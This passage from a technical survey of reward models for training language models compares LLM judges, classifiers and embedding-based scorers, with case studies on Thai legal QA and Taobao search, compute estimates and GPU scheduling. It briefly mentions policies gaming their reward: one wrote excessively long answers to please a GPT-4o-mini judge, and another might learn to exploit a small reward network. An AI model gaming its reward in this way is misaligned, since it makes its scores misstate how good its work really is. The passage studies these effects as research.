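*Typhoon-S* (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026), a smaller project and a closer parallel, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions on Thai law. The model initially got only 5.9% right. A prompted judge compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it 0, 1 or 2. This mark made up 90% of the reward, and correct formatting made up the rest. At the initial success rate, nearly 40% of groups of eight answers would contain a correct one. In some of the other groups, a mark of 1 gives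 the policy something to learn from.

GRPO raised accuracy by ten points to 15.8%. The test had only about 300 questions, but the gain is about four standard errors. The researchers appear to have used the same judge for training and final marking, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. In pilot runs, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge led the policy to write excessively long answers. Switching to GPT-5-nano, which reasons before answering, reduced the problem. The two judges also differ in other ways, so this is stronger evidence for the newer judge than for reasoning in general. Training took about a day on four GPUs, which is within reach of a small team.

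### A classifier and a judge in product search

*SHE* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare industrial comparison of the two kinds of reward. The researchers trained a policy to grade how well a product matches a search on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The policy has 42 billion parameters, of which 3.5 billion are active at a time. It interprets the search and the product, checks the category and attributes, and then gives a grade.

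An appendix compares ordinary GRPO with versions that add a reward model, on 13,000 samples of live data.

| Reward | Macro F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a reward model | 77.04 | – |
| With a classifier | 77.31 | 0.27 |
| With a generative reward model | 77.66 | 0.62 |

The generative model beat the classifier by 0.35 points. Jiao and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. As a rough guide, if two of the trained policies differed in whether they were right on 10% of the samples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 0.28 points. On that assumption, the generative model's lead over the classifier is 1.3 standard errors, and its gain over plain GRPO is 2.2. Macro F1 is usually noisier than accuracy because it weights all grades equally, so a few mistakes on a rare grade can move it noticeably.

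The researchers also don't give the classifier's size or training data. In their main experiments, the generative reward model has 13 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 examples with human judgements, then from reinforcement learning on 13,000 more. If the classifier was smaller or had less data, that could explain the whole difference, so the generative reward model may have only a small advantage or none. The researchers also preferred the generative reward model because a classifier gives a score without an explanation, which makes faults harder to diagnose.

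In the full method, the generative model scores only the two interpretation steps. Human labels supply the reward for category and attributes, which have correct answers. Training takes about 1.5 times the resources of the standard methods and usually lasts one or two days. Relevance improved, but orders and sales at first fell slightly because many of the relevant products sold poorly. The company had to change how it selected products for the model to grade.

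### The computation in one training step

A judge's cost depends on its size, on how much it writes and on how many comparisons it makes. The estimate below separates these for a small policy, under the following assumptions:

- The policy has 1.5 billion parameters and writes 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, as in Nano's training, so there are 2,048 answers.
- Prompts and answers have 500 tokens each, and a judge's instructions add 200.
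- A reasoning judge writes 1,000 tokens per verdict, and an answer-only judge writes one.
- The encoder has 150 million parameters, and all other reward models have eight billion.
- A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on.
- The estimate ignores the extra cost of attention over long texts and any savings from reusing work on repeated text.

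Writing the answers, running them through the frozen copy and updating the policy then take about 28 quadrillion operations. The last column compares the number of operations each reward takes with that figure.

| Reward | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations (quadrillions) | Relative to the rest of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2,048 | 2.0 million | 0 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
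| 8B classifier | 2,048 | 2.0 million | 0 | 33 | 1.2 |
| Answer-only judge, single answers | 2,048 | 2.5 million | 2,048 | 39 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning judge, single answers | 2,048 | 2.5 million | 2.0 million | 72 | 2.6 |
| Reasoning judge, each answer against the next | 2,048 | 3.5 million | 2.0 million | 88 | 3.2 |
| Answer-only judge, all pairs | 15,360 | 26.1 million | 15,360 | 418 | 15 |
| Reasoning judge, all pairs | 15,360 | 26.1 million | 15.4 million | 664 | 24 |

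The reasoning judge needs about 117 times as much computation as the encoder when both score single answers. The judge's larger size accounts for a factor of 53, and its instructions and written reasoning for only 2.2. An eight-billion-parameter classifier takes more computation than the rest of the step, so choosing a classifier saves little computation unless it is also small, as Pan's TinyRM is. Comparing all pairs adds far more computation than written reasoning does. Using eight fixed anchors per prompt, as *RRC* does, would take 16,384 calls, slightly more than comparing all pairs.

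Counting operations understates how long reasoning takes, because a model can read a whole text at once but has to write one token at a time. If writing a token takes five times as long as reading one, the reasoning judge takes about five times as long as the answer-only judge on single answers, although it performs only 1.8 times as many operations.

The judge takes a smaller share of the computation if the policy itself reasons at length. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a policy trained with a generative reward model can write up to 12,000 tokens per answer. Suppose the small policy writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token answer, and the judge reads only the answer. The rest of the step then takes about 335 quadrillion operations. Comparing each answer with the next would add about 25% to that, instead of more than 300%. The judge's computation therefore matters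 most for small policies that write short answers, such as a GPT-2 that continues film reviews.

Idle GPUs add to the cost of training with a generative reward model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, point out that scoring with such a model is a full language-model workload, which competes with the policy for GPUs. Most systems either take turns writing answers, scoring them and training the policy on the same GPUs, or give each job its own fixed set. Both arrangements leave GPUs partly idle, for instance while the last few long answers finish. Their system moves GPUs between the three jobs within seconds. On clusters of up to 128 GPUs, it processed 1.5 to 2.05 times as much work in the same time. In one run it reached the same results in about 30 hours instead of more than 50, so poor scheduling can waste nearly half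 of a training budget.

### Reward models that reuse embeddings

The learned reward that needs the least compute avoids running a separate language model. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) train a very small model to score an answer from its embedding, which is a language model's internal representation of the answer. One version is a three-layer network with fewer than 600,000 parameters. Another uses LightGBM, a standard program for building decision trees.

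The researchers measured how long each reward model took to train on 10,000 samples and evaluate 4,000. The embedding-based models used precomputed embeddings.

| Reward model | Ordinary processor | Tesla V100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on embeddings | 8 seconds | – |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-2 | More than 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma 2B, trained with LoRA | – | 4,755 seconds |

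The small network on a CPU was about 170 times as fast as Gemma 2B on a GPU. Sun and colleagues compared quality by treating a larger reward model's preferences as correct and introducing errors into about 5% to 45% of the training labels. The embedding-based models beat the GPT-2 classifier throughout and matched the Gemma classifier on harmlessness. On helpfulness they fell behind Gemma, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels. The embedding-based models were most competitive when labels were few or unreliable, as they often are for a small team with a new task.

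This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that a linear classifier can extract judgements from a small model's internal representation that do not appear in its written verdicts. It could also suit RLHF particularly well, because training with a KL penalty already runs every answer through the frozen copy of the policy, so the embeddings would need no extra pass. In the cost example, scoring all 2,048 answers with the small network would take a negligible 2.5 billion or so operations. But Sun and colleagues tested how well the scores ranked and selected finished answers, not how a policy behaves when it trains on them. A policy might quickly learn to exploit such a small network, and a small frozen copy may not represent the qualities the reward is supposed to measure.
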